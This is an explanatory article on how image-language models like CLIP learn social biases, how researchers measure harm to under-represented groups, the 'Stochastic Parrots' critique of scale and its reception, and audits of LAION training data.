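# Harms to under-represented groups in large image-language models, and the costs of scale

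## How image-language models are trained, and how harm to a group is measured

An image-language model learns from images paired with text, and can match images to text, describe images or generate them from a description. Photo search, content moderation, chatbots that accept pictures and image generators all use such models. The best known is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, and the name now also covers the many models that other groups have trained in the same way. These models learn mostly from pictures and captions on the web. Researchers call groups under-represented if they appear there rarely relative to their number, or mostly in narrow or hostile contexts. The models often work less well for these groups and sometimes attach insulting or stereotyped labels to them. Since 2021 critics have also argued that making the models ever larger uses more energy and money and makes representation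 less fair, and that these burdens fall on the people who gain least. Judging either complaint requires knowing roughly how the models learn and what researchers measure when they report that a model is biased.

### Learning from pairs

CLIP consists of two neural networks. The image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, and the text encoder turns a caption into another list of the same length. These lists are called embeddings. Researchers usually compare two embeddings by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. An encoder's parameters are the numbers that determine how it computes an embedding, and training changes them a little at a time. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) compares 194 public models with between 63 million and 3.6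 billion parameters.

Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, uses broad web data and comes before any adaptation to a task. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, which was trained on 400 million image-caption pairs. The public LAION datasets, which others have used to train open versions of CLIP, contain up to 5 billion pairs. SigLIP 2, Google DeepMind's successor to CLIP, was trained on data from a collection of 10 billion images, with 90% of the training pairs taken from English-language pages (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, *SigLIP 2*, 2025). "Scale" can mean the number of parameters, the amount of data or the amount of computation, and a developer can increase one without the others.

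CLIP's training objective is contrastive: it rewards the encoders for placing each image near its own caption and away from everyone else's. Take a batch of $N$ pairs, and let $s_{ij}$ be the cosine similarity between image $i$ and caption $j$, divided by a number $\tau$ called the temperature. The quantity that training tries to make small, which Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025) set out in *Data Matters Most*, is then

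$$L=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j}e^{s_{ij}}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j}e^{s_{ji}}}\right)$$

The first fraction is image $i$'s score with its own caption, divided by the sum of its scores with all captions in the batch. The second is the same calculation for the caption, compared against all images in the batch. The temperature $\tau$, which training also adjusts, controls how strongly differences in similarity affect these fractions.

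Suppose a batch has three photographs, with the captions "nurse on the night shift", "dog on a beach" and "my new red bicycle". Before training, the nurse's photograph is about equally similar to all three captions, so the right one gets a third of the score and the loss for that photograph is $\log 3$, or 1.10. After some training, its similarity is 0.3 to its own caption and 0.1 to each of the other two. With a temperature of 0.1, the right caption gets $e^3/(e^3+2e)$, or 79%, of the score, and the loss falls to 0.24. Training raises the similarity of matching pairs and lowers that of mismatched ones. CLIP was trained on batches of 32,768 pairs, so each image was compared with 32,767 captions from other pairs as well as its own.

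The formula has no term for gender, race, age, disability or income. Its only inputs are images and captions, so any social association in the finished model must have come from them. For example, if most photographs with "nurse" in the caption show women, moving the text embedding of "nurse" towards visual features common in pictures of women lowers the loss, even if no caption mentions a woman. Al Sahili and colleagues add that common captions dominate training, because the adjustments depend on what occurs together in the batches.

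Developers can still use group labels earlier, when they choose the data. Tschannen and colleagues filtered the training data for SigLIP 2 to reduce bias with respect to sensitive attributes. They also used a different loss, which classifies each image-caption pair in the batch separately as matching or not, and added other training objectives. *CLIP the Bias* (2024), a study of data balancing, distinguishes between representation bias (how often a group appears) and association bias (what it appears alongside), either of which a filter might correct. Further training on balanced data worked well against representation bias and less well against association bias. This is roughly what one would expect, since evening out the number of women and men in a dataset does not by itself remove an association between women and nursing.

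### Labelling pictures without training for the task

A trained CLIP model can sort pictures into categories that nobody prepared it for. The user writes a list of candidate labels, puts each into a sentence such as "a photo of a nurse", and computes the similarity between each sentence and the picture. The answer is the label with the highest similarity:

$$f(x)=\arg\max_{c}\ \cos\bigl(v(x),\,e(t_c)\bigr)$$

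where $t_c$ is the sentence for label $c$. This is zero-shot classification. It is cheap and flexible, and it always returns one of the candidates, however bad they all are. Offered only "thief" and "gorilla" for a portrait, the procedure will output one of them.

The list of labels affects the result, sometimes greatly. In *Evaluating CLIP*, OpenAI researchers Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues (2021) gave the company's model 10,000 portraits and 21 labels: fourteen combinations of race and gender, three labels related to crime, and "animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan". Of the people who looked between 10 and 19 years old, 29.5% got a crime-related or non-human label. When the researchers added the label "child" and ran the same model on the same portraits, the figure dropped to 14.7%. For people in their thirties, it barely changed, from 13.9% to 13.4%.

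Accuracy also depends on which descriptions the model has to choose from. On stills from surveillance cameras, Radford and colleagues found that CLIP picked the right description 91.8% of the time, but only 51.1% when the candidates included one that was close but wrong. If a system reports every label above a certain score, rather than only the best one, the results also depend on that cut-off. Agarwal and colleagues tested this with portraits of members of the US Congress. At a high cut-off, both women and men got labels like "lawmaker", but at a lower one "nanny" began to appear for women and "mobster" for men.

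A derogatory label in a zero-shot test therefore depends on both the model and the tester's list of labels. The test is good evidence that the association exists in the model, but people will encounter it in practice only if someone builds a product whose list contains that word or a similar one.

The association can also reach users through other systems that reuse the encoders. The image encoder in the chat model Qwen3-VL starts from the published SigLIP 2 weights, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). Joining a ready-made image encoder to a language model is standard practice. In *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) built 210 such models from 70 encoders and three language models. Image generators tend to reuse the text encoder instead. Early versions of Stable Diffusion, a widely used open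 generator, used only CLIP to interpret the user's request, according to the survey *Generative Models* (2026). *Exploring Multimodal Diffusion Transformers for Enhanced Prompt-based Image Editing* (2025) reports that version 3 uses two CLIP text encoders together with T5, a text-only encoder from Google, while the generator FLUX.1 relies mainly on T5 and uses CLIP for a summary of the request.

Reusing an image encoder is common but no longer universal. Some current models, including Google's Gemma 4 12B, feed image patches straight into the language model, as Ge, Li and Qiu (2026) describe in *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* When a developer does reuse an encoder, later training can weaken or strengthen the associations the model inherits from it. A bias score for CLIP is therefore a poor substitute for testing the chatbot or generator built on it, though it is a reason to run that test.

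### Three kinds of harm

Representational harm occurs when a model's output demeans a group, stereotypes it or leaves it out. In the standard example, which predates CLIP, the picture-sorting service Google Photos labelled the faces of African Americans as gorillas. *FairFace* (Kärkkäinen and Joo, 2019) cites this case alongside Nikon cameras that displayed the message "did someone blink?" when the people in the picture were Asian. The Nikon case is a performance gap, a difference in accuracy between groups on the same task. The camera's detector worked worse on Asian people's eyes, and the message may well have felt like an insult even though nobody meant it as one.

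Unfair allocation concerns who gets a job, medical care or a security guard's attention. Radford and colleagues gave the example of a user who has CLIP pick out shoplifters in pictures from a department store, and warned that AI may be unfit for this task. *Evaluating the Fairness of Discriminative Foundation Models in Computer Vision* (2023) lists less obvious uses with the same problem, such as sorting people into professionals and non-professionals or retrieving pictures of doctors from a collection.

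These harms overlap, since the gorilla label was also a plain error, but they require different evidence. Testers need pictures with known right answers to find a performance gap. Stereotyping often involves labels with no right answer, such as which of two strangers looks more like a criminal. Allocation harm depends on what an institution does with the output, so a test of the model alone cannot establish it. A store could use a fairly even-handed model to follow the wrong customers, while a heavily biased model causes no allocation harm if nobody uses it to make decisions.

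### What the measures count

The association score is the most direct measure, because it works on the embeddings themselves and needs no list of competing labels. Take a word $c$ and compute its cosine similarity to each picture in a set of women and a set of men. Let $m_F$ be the average for the women's pictures, $m_M$ the average for the men's, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation over both sets together. The score that Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, use is

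$$d(c)=\frac{m_F-m_M}{\sigma}$$

If "nurse" has an average similarity of 0.26 to the women's pictures and 0.24 to the men's, and the standard deviation of all the similarities is 0.02, the score is 1.0. A score of zero would mean no difference, and a negative score would mean that the word is more similar to the men's pictures.

A common variant compares two groups on two sets of words or pictures, one pleasant and one unpleasant. Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, ran 26 such tests on 131 CLIP models and counted a score of 0.2 or more as an effect. Their tests include flowers against insects, where both people and models associate flowers more strongly with pleasantness, which harms nobody. A score above zero therefore shows only that the model has learned an association, and calling it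 a harm requires a further argument about the group and the word. Ghate and colleagues treat "women are more pleasant than men" as the expected stereotype, so a positive gender score in their work means that the model associates women more strongly with pleasantness.

Girrbach and colleagues used the association score to test the claim that bias enters through the data. For each of more than two thousand words for occupations and social roles, they took the LAION-400M captions that contained the word and came with pictures of only men or only women. They computed the proportion of these pictures that showed women and compared it with the association score of a CLIP model trained on the same dataset. A linear fit accounted for 57% to 71% of the variation in the model's gender bias, depending on which photographs they used to probe it, which strongly supports the claim for gender. The rest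 of the variation might come from indirect associations between words, or from training, which does not necessarily reproduce the proportions in the data. The comparison for race was inconclusive because too few of the captions came with pictures of people who were not white.

Max skew moves from similarities to labels. Let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be the shares of two groups that receive some label, such as "criminal", as the top result. Then

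$$S_{A,B}=\frac{\max(p_A,\,p_B)}{\min(p_A,\,p_B)}-1$$

which is the higher rate divided by the lower, minus one. In the worked example of Al Sahili and colleagues, 12% of portraits of Black men and 8% of portraits of White men get the label. The skew is $0.12/0.08-1$, or 0.50: the label lands on Black men 50% more often.

If the rates were instead 0.2% and 0.1%, the skew would be 1.0, twice as large. But with 10,000 portraits from each group, rates of 12% and 8% mean that 400 more Black men than White men get the label, while rates of 0.2% and 0.1% mean a difference of 10. When the label is rare, a large skew can also depend on very few portraits. The test set that Al Sahili and colleagues used has about 1,560 portraits per race, so 0.2% is three people and 0.1% is one or two. If the lower rate is zero, the skew is undefined. For race, the published number is usually an average over every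 pair of groups (21 pairs for seven groups), which can hide a severe disparity between two of them.

For these reasons the skew should be reported with the harm rate, the share of all images, across groups, that get the harmful label. The two measures can rank models in opposite orders. On the same portraits, Al Sahili and colleagues measured a gender skew of 2.65 for crime labels in a large model trained on 2 billion LAION pairs, and 1.19 in one of OpenAI's smaller CLIP models. But the LAION model attached crime labels to 3% of the people and OpenAI's to 8%. Which model is worse depends on whether one cares more about the disparity or about the number of people labeled as criminals.

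To measure performance gaps, testers divide the pictures into subgroups, compute the accuracy in each and report the lowest, which is called worst-group accuracy. Sarridis and colleagues use CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. The task is to tell blond hair from other hair, and the subgroups are the four combinations of hair colour and gender. Blond men are the smallest subgroup and usually the one with the lowest accuracy, because a model that has linked blond hair with women can classify most pictures correctly by using gender to guess hair colour. If blond men are 2% of the pictures, and a model is right on half of them and on 95% of each other subgroup, its overall accuracy is 94% but its worst-group accuracy is 50%.

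A model can have high average accuracy and still do much worse on one subgroup. Sarridis and colleagues report three models that scored 83% to 85% on ImageNet, the standard test of object recognition, but whose worst-group accuracy on a harder benchmark ranged from 31% to 86%. That benchmark consists of cars on misleading backgrounds, with no people to classify, so it shows how badly an average can hide a weakness but gives little evidence about any social group. Worst-group accuracy also depends on how the tester defines the subgroups. A dataset that records only gender, for example, can't reveal a failure specific to older women with dark skin.

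### Labels for how people look

All of these measures require a group label for each person, and in most tests someone else assigns that label based on the person's appearance. FairFace, the face dataset behind many of the results for CLIP, is typical. Kärkkäinen and Joo collected 108,501 pictures, mainly from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and paid three online workers to judge the race, gender and age group of each face. If at least two agreed, their answer became the label. The researchers then trained a model on these labels and rechecked by hand the pictures for which its predictions differed from the labels. Al Sahili and colleagues mistakenly describe the race labels as "self-identified", though the people in the photographs had no say in them. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) is more careful and uses "black-annotated" and "white-annotated" throughout.

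Labels for race are unreliable. Girrbach and colleagues had two people label the same 648 images, and the two labelers' agreement on race had a kappa of 0.654, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Much of the disagreement was among the White, Latino and Middle Eastern categories, and between East Asian and Southeast Asian. Such errors mix the groups together, which tends to make a real difference between them look smaller. Gender labels are more consistent. On the same images, no person was labeled "male" by the automatic method and "female" by a human, or the reverse, though the automatic and human labels sometimes differed on whether a person's gender was clear. The scheme has no category for people who are neither, so the results cannot show how models treat them.

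Perceived labels are right for some purposes. A model that receives only a photograph can react only to appearance, so a test for that kind of stereotyping should sort people by appearance too. The labels are much weaker evidence about people who identify with a group but do not look to an online worker as if they belong to it. They provide no evidence about groups missing from the labelling scheme. Kärkkäinen and Joo found so few pictures of Native Americans, Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders that they discarded those categories, so every test that uses FairFace's race labels leaves them out too.

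## The 2021 "Stochastic Parrots" argument against ever larger models

The best-known argument against making models ever larger comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), presented at a computing conference on fairness that March. It is about language models, which learn from text alone by predicting words from the words around them. Emily Bender is a computational linguist at the University of Washington. Timnit Gebru had co-led Google's ethical AI team until a dispute over a draft of the paper. The other named authors were Angelina McMillan-Major, also at Washington, and Gebru's Google colleague Margaret Mitchell, under the pseudonym "Shmargaret Shmitchell". The paper hardly discusses images, but much of its argument applies to CLIP, which also learns from text that people put on the web.

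In the lecture slides *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, Bender (2022) described the 2021 paper as a survey and position paper with no new data analysis or experiments. It reviews other people's findings and draws conclusions, some of which go well beyond those findings. The paper uses "size" to mean both the number of parameters and the amount of training data, which had grown at very different rates. BERT, a Google model from 2019, had 340 million parameters and 16 gigabytes of training text. Google's Switch-C, from 2021, had 1.57 trillion parameters and 745 gigabytes of text, or about 4,600 times as many parameters but only 47 times as much text.

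### Energy, money and who pays

Training large models takes a lot of electricity and money. Bender and colleagues took their main figures from a 2019 study by Emma Strubell and others. Strubell's team estimated that training one translation model, including an automated search for the best network design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, though other researchers have since disputed this figure. The average person is responsible for about 5 tonnes a year. The team also estimated that such a search cost $150,000 in computing and gained 0.1 points on BLEU, a 100-point scale of translation quality. By then, the computation used to train the largest models had grown 300,000-fold in six years.

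"Stochastic Parrots" gives no energy figure for GPT-3 or Switch-C, the largest models it discusses, so the claim that they use far more energy is an extrapolation from smaller models, which is reasonable for models of similar design. According to the paper, running a popular model may eventually use more energy than training it, in which case a model that takes more energy to train but less to run could be the better choice.

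"Stochastic Parrots" asks whether it is fair for people in the Maldives, which the sea may cover by 2100, to bear the environmental costs of ever larger English models when nobody builds similar models for Dhivehi, the language spoken there. It raises the same question about 800,000 people affected by floods in Sudan and the lack of similar models for Sudanese Arabic. The paper cites research showing that climate change hits marginalised communities first, but it does not estimate how much of the damage comes from language models. If a training run emits a few hundred tonnes, it contributes negligibly to any particular flood, since the world emits tens of billions of tonnes a year. In 2021, then, the argument was mostly about principle and about where the growth in models was heading.

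The other half of the complaint, that these communities gain little, depends on how well models work in their languages, and the paper reports mixed evidence on this. One study found that a version of BERT trained on 104 languages did better in four low-resource languages than single-language models trained on comparable amounts of data. But a survey of 29 tasks found that single-language models with more data or a more specialised design generally did better. A large shared model can therefore help speakers of a small language, so the claim that they gain little is weaker than the Maldives example suggests.

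### Who gets into the training data

Bender and colleagues trace how text gets from its writers into a training set and argue that every step favours dominant views. Internet users are disproportionately young and from rich countries. OpenAI built GPT-2's training set from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and a 2016 survey found that 67% of Reddit users in the United States were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. On Wikipedia, only 8.8% to 15% of contributors were women or girls. Some people then leave platforms or lose their accounts. One researcher documented cases in which Twitter suspended people who had received death threats while the senders kept their accounts.

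Web crawlers collect pages by following links, so they easily miss blogs with few incoming links, such as those where some older people write about ageism. Developers then filter the collected pages. For GPT-3, OpenAI kept the pages that most resembled those linked from Reddit, along with Wikipedia and books. Google's Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4) excludes every page that contains any of about 400 "bad" words, most of them sexual. The list includes "twink", a slang term among gay men, so the filter removes some of their own discussions along with pornography.

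The surveys are good evidence about who used those sites. There was much less evidence on filtering in 2021, and "Stochastic Parrots" acknowledges that nobody had measured what else OpenAI's filter removed. It says that C4's word list would "undoubtedly" weaken the influence of LGBTQ spaces online. Bender softened this to "likely" in 2022 and pointed to a newer study of the dataset. The paper also claims that white supremacist and misogynistic views are more common in the training data than in the general population. It cites a count of 63,000 documents from banned Reddit forums in GPT-2's data but no comparison with the population, so this claim is also inferred from who takes part.

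"Stochastic Parrots" concludes that relying on dataset size to include diverse viewpoints is "doomed to failure". This prediction is stronger than the paper's evidence supports. If a group writes a share $s$ of the text that survives every step, a dataset of $N$ documents contains $sN$ of the group's documents. When $s$ is 0.1%, going from a million documents to a billion raises the group's total from a thousand to a million, while its share stays the same.

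A larger dataset with the same proportions helps if the model needs a certain amount of text to handle a dialect, but it changes little if the model's associations follow those proportions, as CLIP's gender associations largely do. Only tests on models trained on datasets of different sizes can show which is the case, and the paper contains none.

### Value-lock

Training data also preserves the language of the years in which people wrote it. Social movements try to change that language, as MeToo did for sexual harassment. Bender and colleagues cite a study of Wikipedia during the growth of Black Lives Matter, when editors wrote about new police shootings of Black people sooner than before and went back to add and update articles on earlier ones. A model trained before these changes would have learned from the older record. Bender and colleagues use the term value-lock for the risk that technology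 built on a language model keeps older, less inclusive attitudes in circulation. They add that movements the media ignore may be missing from even recent data.

The Wikipedia study shows that the text changes, but the claim that models would fall behind was a prediction. "Stochastic Parrots" based it on the view that even large companies probably could not afford to retrain their models fully and often enough. The cost of retraining is plainly a weaker obstacle than it looked in 2021. Bender herself listed five very large new models announced between October 2021 and July 2022, and developers now release new versions several times a year. Some of these versions are older models with further training, which may update them less than training from scratch would.

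Even so, recent models are somewhat out of date. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, asked four of them, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, how people in 40 countries would answer questions about religion, obedience, national pride and other topics. They compared the answers with the World Values Survey, which repeats the same questions in rounds about seven years apart. For each country whose values had changed measurably, they found the survey round closest to the model's answer. On average, that round was 4.5 to 7 years older than the latest one, depending on the model, which is a lag of up to one round.

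In the ten countries that had moved steadily in one direction, the models typically reproduced only 45% to 68% of the change. Including the year of the latest survey in the question barely helped. This looks like a mild form of value-lock in models whose developers can afford to retrain. One likely reason is that old pages stay on the web, so a new crawl also collects decades of earlier writing. But Daryani and colleagues measured national averages, which are poor evidence about how a model treats a minority or picks up a movement's new vocabulary.

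*Hatevolution* (2025) reports that fixed hate-speech benchmarks also become unreliable as the language of hate changes. A model could therefore pass a safety test while missing newer insults.

Bender and colleagues suggested fine-tuning a model (training it a little further) on carefully chosen recent text as a cheaper remedy than full retraining. In 2022 Bender cited work by Irene Solaiman and Christy Dennison as partial proof that this could work.

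### Documentation debt

A developer incurs documentation debt by building a dataset without recording what is in it and letting it grow too large to document later. Bender and colleagues adapted the term from discussions of software code. Without documentation, they argue, developers cannot study the data to find the source of a bias, and people the model harms have no way to hold anyone accountable. They recommend budgeting for documentation when planning a dataset and collecting only as much data as that budget covers.

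C4's 745 gigabytes are roughly 120 billion words, which would take someone reading 250 words a minute without stopping more than 900 years to read. But researchers can also document a dataset using samples and automatic counts, as Mitchell and others did for C4 after its release, in a case study that Bender cites. Missing documentation can therefore sometimes be added later, at least in part. For GPT-3, secrecy was a more basic obstacle than size, because OpenAI had not published the training data and outsiders could not examine even a small sample.

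### Fluent text and the spread of bias

People naturally read fluent text as if somebody meant it. Bender and colleagues attribute this to how conversation works. Listeners constantly guess at a speaker's beliefs and intentions, and readers do the same with a text, even if no person wrote it. They can therefore mistake a stereotype in a model's output for somebody's considered view. Readers who belong to the stereotyped group may feel demeaned. Others may find their prejudices confirmed and treat people worse. Later models may also learn from the same text.

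The paper cites evidence for the start of this chain. Researchers had found that models like GPT-3 could produce toxic sentences from harmless prompts, and that BERT associated phrases about disabled people with negative words. As an example of people acting on a fluent mistake, the paper describes a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after Facebook's translation system turned his "good morning" into "attack them" in Hebrew. The harm was serious, but the case involved a translation error in a short phrase, so it is weak evidence about stereotypes or very large models. The paper also predicted that readers of generated text would discriminate more and that future models would absorb the bias.

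Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *The Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine*, review the growing research on "model collapse", in which models trained on other models' output lose quality and variety, with rare content disappearing first. They cite an estimate that about 30% of the internet was AI-generated by 2025, and argue that communities with little text online will lose the most. In a theoretical model they use, cutting the error tenfold takes ten times as much data if people wrote all of it, but a hundred times as much if a tenth of it is synthetic.

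This too is a position paper. Jarvis and colleagues acknowledge that the theoretical model may be too pessimistic and that the most dramatic collapses often come from experiments that unrealistically replace the real data with synthetic data. The risk is plausible, but they do not show that collapse has already made a deployed model worse for a particular community.

The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from the paper's description of a language model as a system that haphazardly stitches together word sequences by probability, "without any reference to meaning". This has not held up as an account of what models can do, because models have since proved open mathematical problems. Bender has evidently not changed her mind, as her *Media* lists a March 2026 op-ed with Alex Hanna whose Italian title is about why ChatGPT seems intelligent without really being so. The paper's objections to scale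 do not depend on the parrot claim, because a data centre uses the same electricity, and Reddit's users are still mostly male, whether or not the model understands anything. Gyges, in *Polly Wants a Better Argument*, rejects the parrot claim but accepts many of the ethical concerns, and suggests that the paper should have been at least two papers. The failure of the parrot claim does weaken the paper's further complaint that work on large language models was drawing effort away from real progress in language understanding.

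### What the authors recommended

Bender and colleagues wanted researchers to plan more before building anything. They recommended that researchers consider the energy and money a project will take, report what it used, and judge models on efficiency as well as accuracy. They also wanted researchers to choose data to suit the task, actively seek out communities under-represented online, and record why they chose the data and whom the model might harm. Their other recommendations were pre-mortems, in which a team imagines that its project has failed and works out why, and consultation with people whom a system will affect even if they never use it. They concluded by asking researchers to consider whether the benefits outweigh the risks, but did not call for a ban on large models.

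"Stochastic Parrots" also considers an objection to its own position, that giving up on ever larger language models could hurt Deaf and hard-of-hearing people, because larger models had helped improve speech recognition and therefore automatic captions. It answers that there may be other ways to improve speech recognition, and that the largest models were usually too slow for live captions anyway. If large models proved essential, it suggests keeping them for this purpose while limiting other harms, for instance by watermarking generated text so that people can detect it. It also cautions that automatic captions are no substitute for human captioning and sign-language interpretation.

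This is a real concession, because a marginalised group may benefit from scale. The reply about alternatives was partly hope. The example also makes it hard to treat "the people who gain least" as one group, since a Deaf English speaker and a Dhivehi speaker in the Maldives may have quite different interests in the same model.

### The dispute at Google

According to Bender, the authors got Google's approval for the draft before submitting it to the conference in October 2020. In late November, Google told Gebru to retract the paper or remove Google employees' names from it. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* includes an email to staff from Jeff Dean, the head of Google AI, and an email by Gebru. Dean wrote that the authors had shared the draft a day before the deadline, although reviews required two weeks, and had submitted it without waiting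 for feedback. He said the reviewers then found that it ignored too much relevant research. Gebru wrote that she had told the company's public relations and policy staff about the paper before writing it, and that managers later ordered her to retract it without telling her who had criticised it.

Gebru then set conditions for staying, including being told the names of everyone consulted in the review. Dean described her departure as a resignation that Google had accepted, but Gebru said Google had fired her. According to MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020), she had asked to negotiate a last day after her vacation, but lost access to her work email before she got back. More than 1,400 Google employees signed a letter of protest, and in February 2021 the company fired Mitchell. The draft seems to have been fairly moderate. An academic who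 read it called it "middle of the road", according to press coverage quoted in Language Log's *Stochastic parrots*.

### Efficiency, benefits and size

Dean specifically objected that the draft discussed the environmental impact of large models but disregarded later research showing much greater efficiency. Bender replied that she was open to adding references. MIT Technology Review, which had obtained the draft, found that it did mention work on more efficient models and on measuring bias, and that it argued these efforts were not enough. The published version names several compressed versions of BERT but says that making them still takes a lot of data and processing. It does not estimate how much efficiency had improved, so Dean had a point for anyone who wants to know a particular model's footprint. But greater efficiency may not reduce the total footprint, because developers can use the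 saved computation to train something larger.

The philosopher of science Michael Lissack made a broader complaint about costs and benefits in *The Slodderwetenschap (Sloppy Science) of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), a response to the draft circulating in December 2020. He praised its authors for raising the question but accused them of presenting advocacy as research. He listed twelve assumptions that he thought they should have stated, including that fairness requires benefits for the worst off and that somebody is fit to decide what belongs in a curated dataset. He also objected that they listed the costs of training without saying how often developers incur them or what anyone gains in return.

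That last criticism is the strongest, and it still applies to much of the published paper, which discusses harms far more than benefits. The captioning passage is the main exception. Lissack's question about curators also matters, because a small, carefully chosen dataset can exclude people just as a crude word filter does. But some of his assumptions are caricatures. He attributed to the authors the view that nothing can offset an environmental cost, whereas the published version recommends weighing costs against benefits. His complaint about the label became somewhat weaker once Bender herself called the work a survey and position paper.

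Yoav Goldberg, a researcher in language technology, agreed with most of the paper but argued in *A criticism of Stochastic Parrots* (2021) that none of the paper's concerns is really about model size. A small model trained on the same web text can be just as racist or sexist, and people who hear only that large models are dangerous may trust small ones too much. The number of parameters also doesn't determine energy use. Switch-C has a huge number of parameters but is comparatively efficient, while some models keep the number low by reusing parameters across layers but still need a lot of computation.

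Gebru answered on social media that "size" included the training data, and the paper's opening lines define it that way. Goldberg replied that in that case the paper had shown only that a large dataset is not enough to ensure diversity, and had given no reason to think that a large, high-quality dataset would be worse than a small one.

Goldberg is right about stereotypes, and his reply fits the paper's section on diversity well. It fits documentation debt less well, because the problem there is the amount of data. The paper also cites a study which found that larger models are more likely to reveal personal information from their training data, so at least one of its concerns is about the size of the model itself. People also use more capable models for more things, so the same bias can reach more people.

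Goldberg's second objection was political. He read the authors as wanting models to reflect the world as it should be, and thought they should have acknowledged the case for models that reflect language as people use it. For instance, a model that has never seen a slur cannot recognise one, which makes it useless for detecting abuse. Readers replied below his post that the paper describes what could happen if a model produces such language and does not prescribe what every model must do. Its authors also criticise word filters for removing text in which people reclaim slurs, which suggests they did not want to ban the words. One reader passed on Bender's point that web text is not a natural sample of how people use language. Training on all of it is therefore also a choice about whose language to represent.

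The authors have since kept to their main concerns. In 2022 Bender said that the development of large models had not slowed and, with some qualification, that documentation had become more common. Mitchell's (2024) written testimony for a US Senate subcommittee, *Oversight of AI*, covered foresight, transparency, and the curation and measurement of data. Slides by Bender (2025) still list environmental harm and financial costs, poorly documented data full of dominant viewpoints, and generated text that misleads people or reproduces oppression.

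## Audits of the training data: who appears, and how they are described

"Stochastic Parrots" inferred the content of web text mainly from who uses the web. For image-language models, researchers can check the data directly, because the German nonprofit LAION publishes its datasets as lists of image links and captions. The captions are alt text, which website owners write to describe pictures to blind visitors and, very often, to rank higher in search results.

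### An early look at LAION-400M

Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021), in *Multimodal datasets*, examined LAION-400M soon after its release. In September 2021, they typed ordinary words into LAION's search page for the dataset. "Asian", "Nigerian", "aunty" and "Latina" all brought up images from pornographic websites, and some of the results depicted rape.

The search page used CLIP, so its results could have reflected CLIP's associations rather than the dataset's contents. Birhane and colleagues therefore searched the captions directly. Of the 34,516 captions containing "desi", a word for South Asian people and culture, 34% had a term like "porn", "sex" or "hot" in the caption or the web address. The figure was 28% for "Latina" and about 16% for "nun".

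LAION had estimated that such material made up less than 1% of the whole dataset, and its automatic tags marked only 164 of the 11,782 suspicious "desi" pairs as unsafe. Birhane and colleagues concluded, probably rightly, that the tags were unreliable. But their own word list was crude, since a plain text search for "hot" also finds "photo" and "hotel", and they gave no figure for captions in general. The audit showed that the dataset contained this material and that innocent words for women of colour led to it, but not how common it was. Birhane and others later reported that hateful captions were more common in a larger LAION dataset.

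### Who is in the pictures

In 2025 Girrbach and colleagues labelled the people in the 91% of the dataset that they could download in 2022. A detector drew boxes around 277 million people. The researchers discarded boxes less than 30 pixels wide or high, because gender labels became unreliable below that size. This left 199.9 million boxes in 107.5 million images. Three multimodal models then labelled samples of several million boxes. The researchers mostly kept the boxes on which all three models agreed, trained a smaller classifier on them, and ran it on all the remaining boxes.

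On held-out boxes, the classifier was right 97.2% of the time for gender and 87.4% for race, but these were boxes on which the models had agreed, so they were easier than average. The comparison with people is more informative. For race, the classifier's agreement with the two human labellers had a kappa of 0.638, almost as high as the 0.654 between the labellers themselves. Its race labels are therefore about as good as one person's, and a better classifier could not do much about the disagreement between people.

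About 42% of the boxes show men and 35% show women, with the rest unclear or mixed. White-appearing people make up about 28%, roughly four times the share of Black-appearing people, the next largest group. More than half of the boxes have no race label because the classifier found no usable visual cues. Only 17% of the images show both men and women. This affects training because each caption describes a whole image. A model can link the caption "surgeon" to men much more easily from a picture of only men than from one of a mixed operating team.

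Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2026), in *Unmasking LAION-5B*, did a similar count for the larger dataset. They sampled about a million links from its English and multilingual parts, but fewer than half of the links still led to the original image. After discarding small faces, they had 79,902 left. They then used two existing face classifiers, FairFace and DeepFace, to estimate each person's age, gender and race.

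According to both classifiers, 50% to 60% of the faces were White, and people aged 20 to 39 were heavily over-represented. Women were relatively common among the young faces but scarce among the older ones. The multilingual part, which has captions in other languages, was only slightly more diverse by race and age and had an even larger male majority.

The two classifiers disagreed on the size of that majority, with FairFace putting men at 57% to 61% and DeepFace at over 70%. With this many faces, the sampling error is about half a percentage point, so the choice of classifier affects the estimate far more than sampling does. The classifiers may also share errors. FairFace, for instance, recognises race correctly for 94% of White faces but only 75% of others.

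The racial composition agrees fairly well with the count for LAION-400M. If 28% of all boxes in LAION-400M are labelled White and more than half have no race label, then White people make up at least 56% of the boxes with a race label. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues judged under-representation against equal shares for six groups, or about 16% each, which is convenient but matches neither the world's population nor its internet users.

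### What the captions associate with them

A group can be common in a dataset and still appear mostly in bad company. Girrbach and colleagues collected the images whose captions contained any of 63 words related to crime, such as "thief", "terrorist", "arrest" and "fraud". For each group $g$ they then computed

$$\Delta_g=\frac{\text{share of }g\text{ among images with crime words}}{\text{share of }g\text{ in the dataset}}-1$$

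leaving out images in which the group was unclear or mixed. A value of 100% means that the group is twice as common among the crime captions as one would expect from its overall share.

| Perceived group | Change with crime words |
|---|---|
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Men | +57% |
| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

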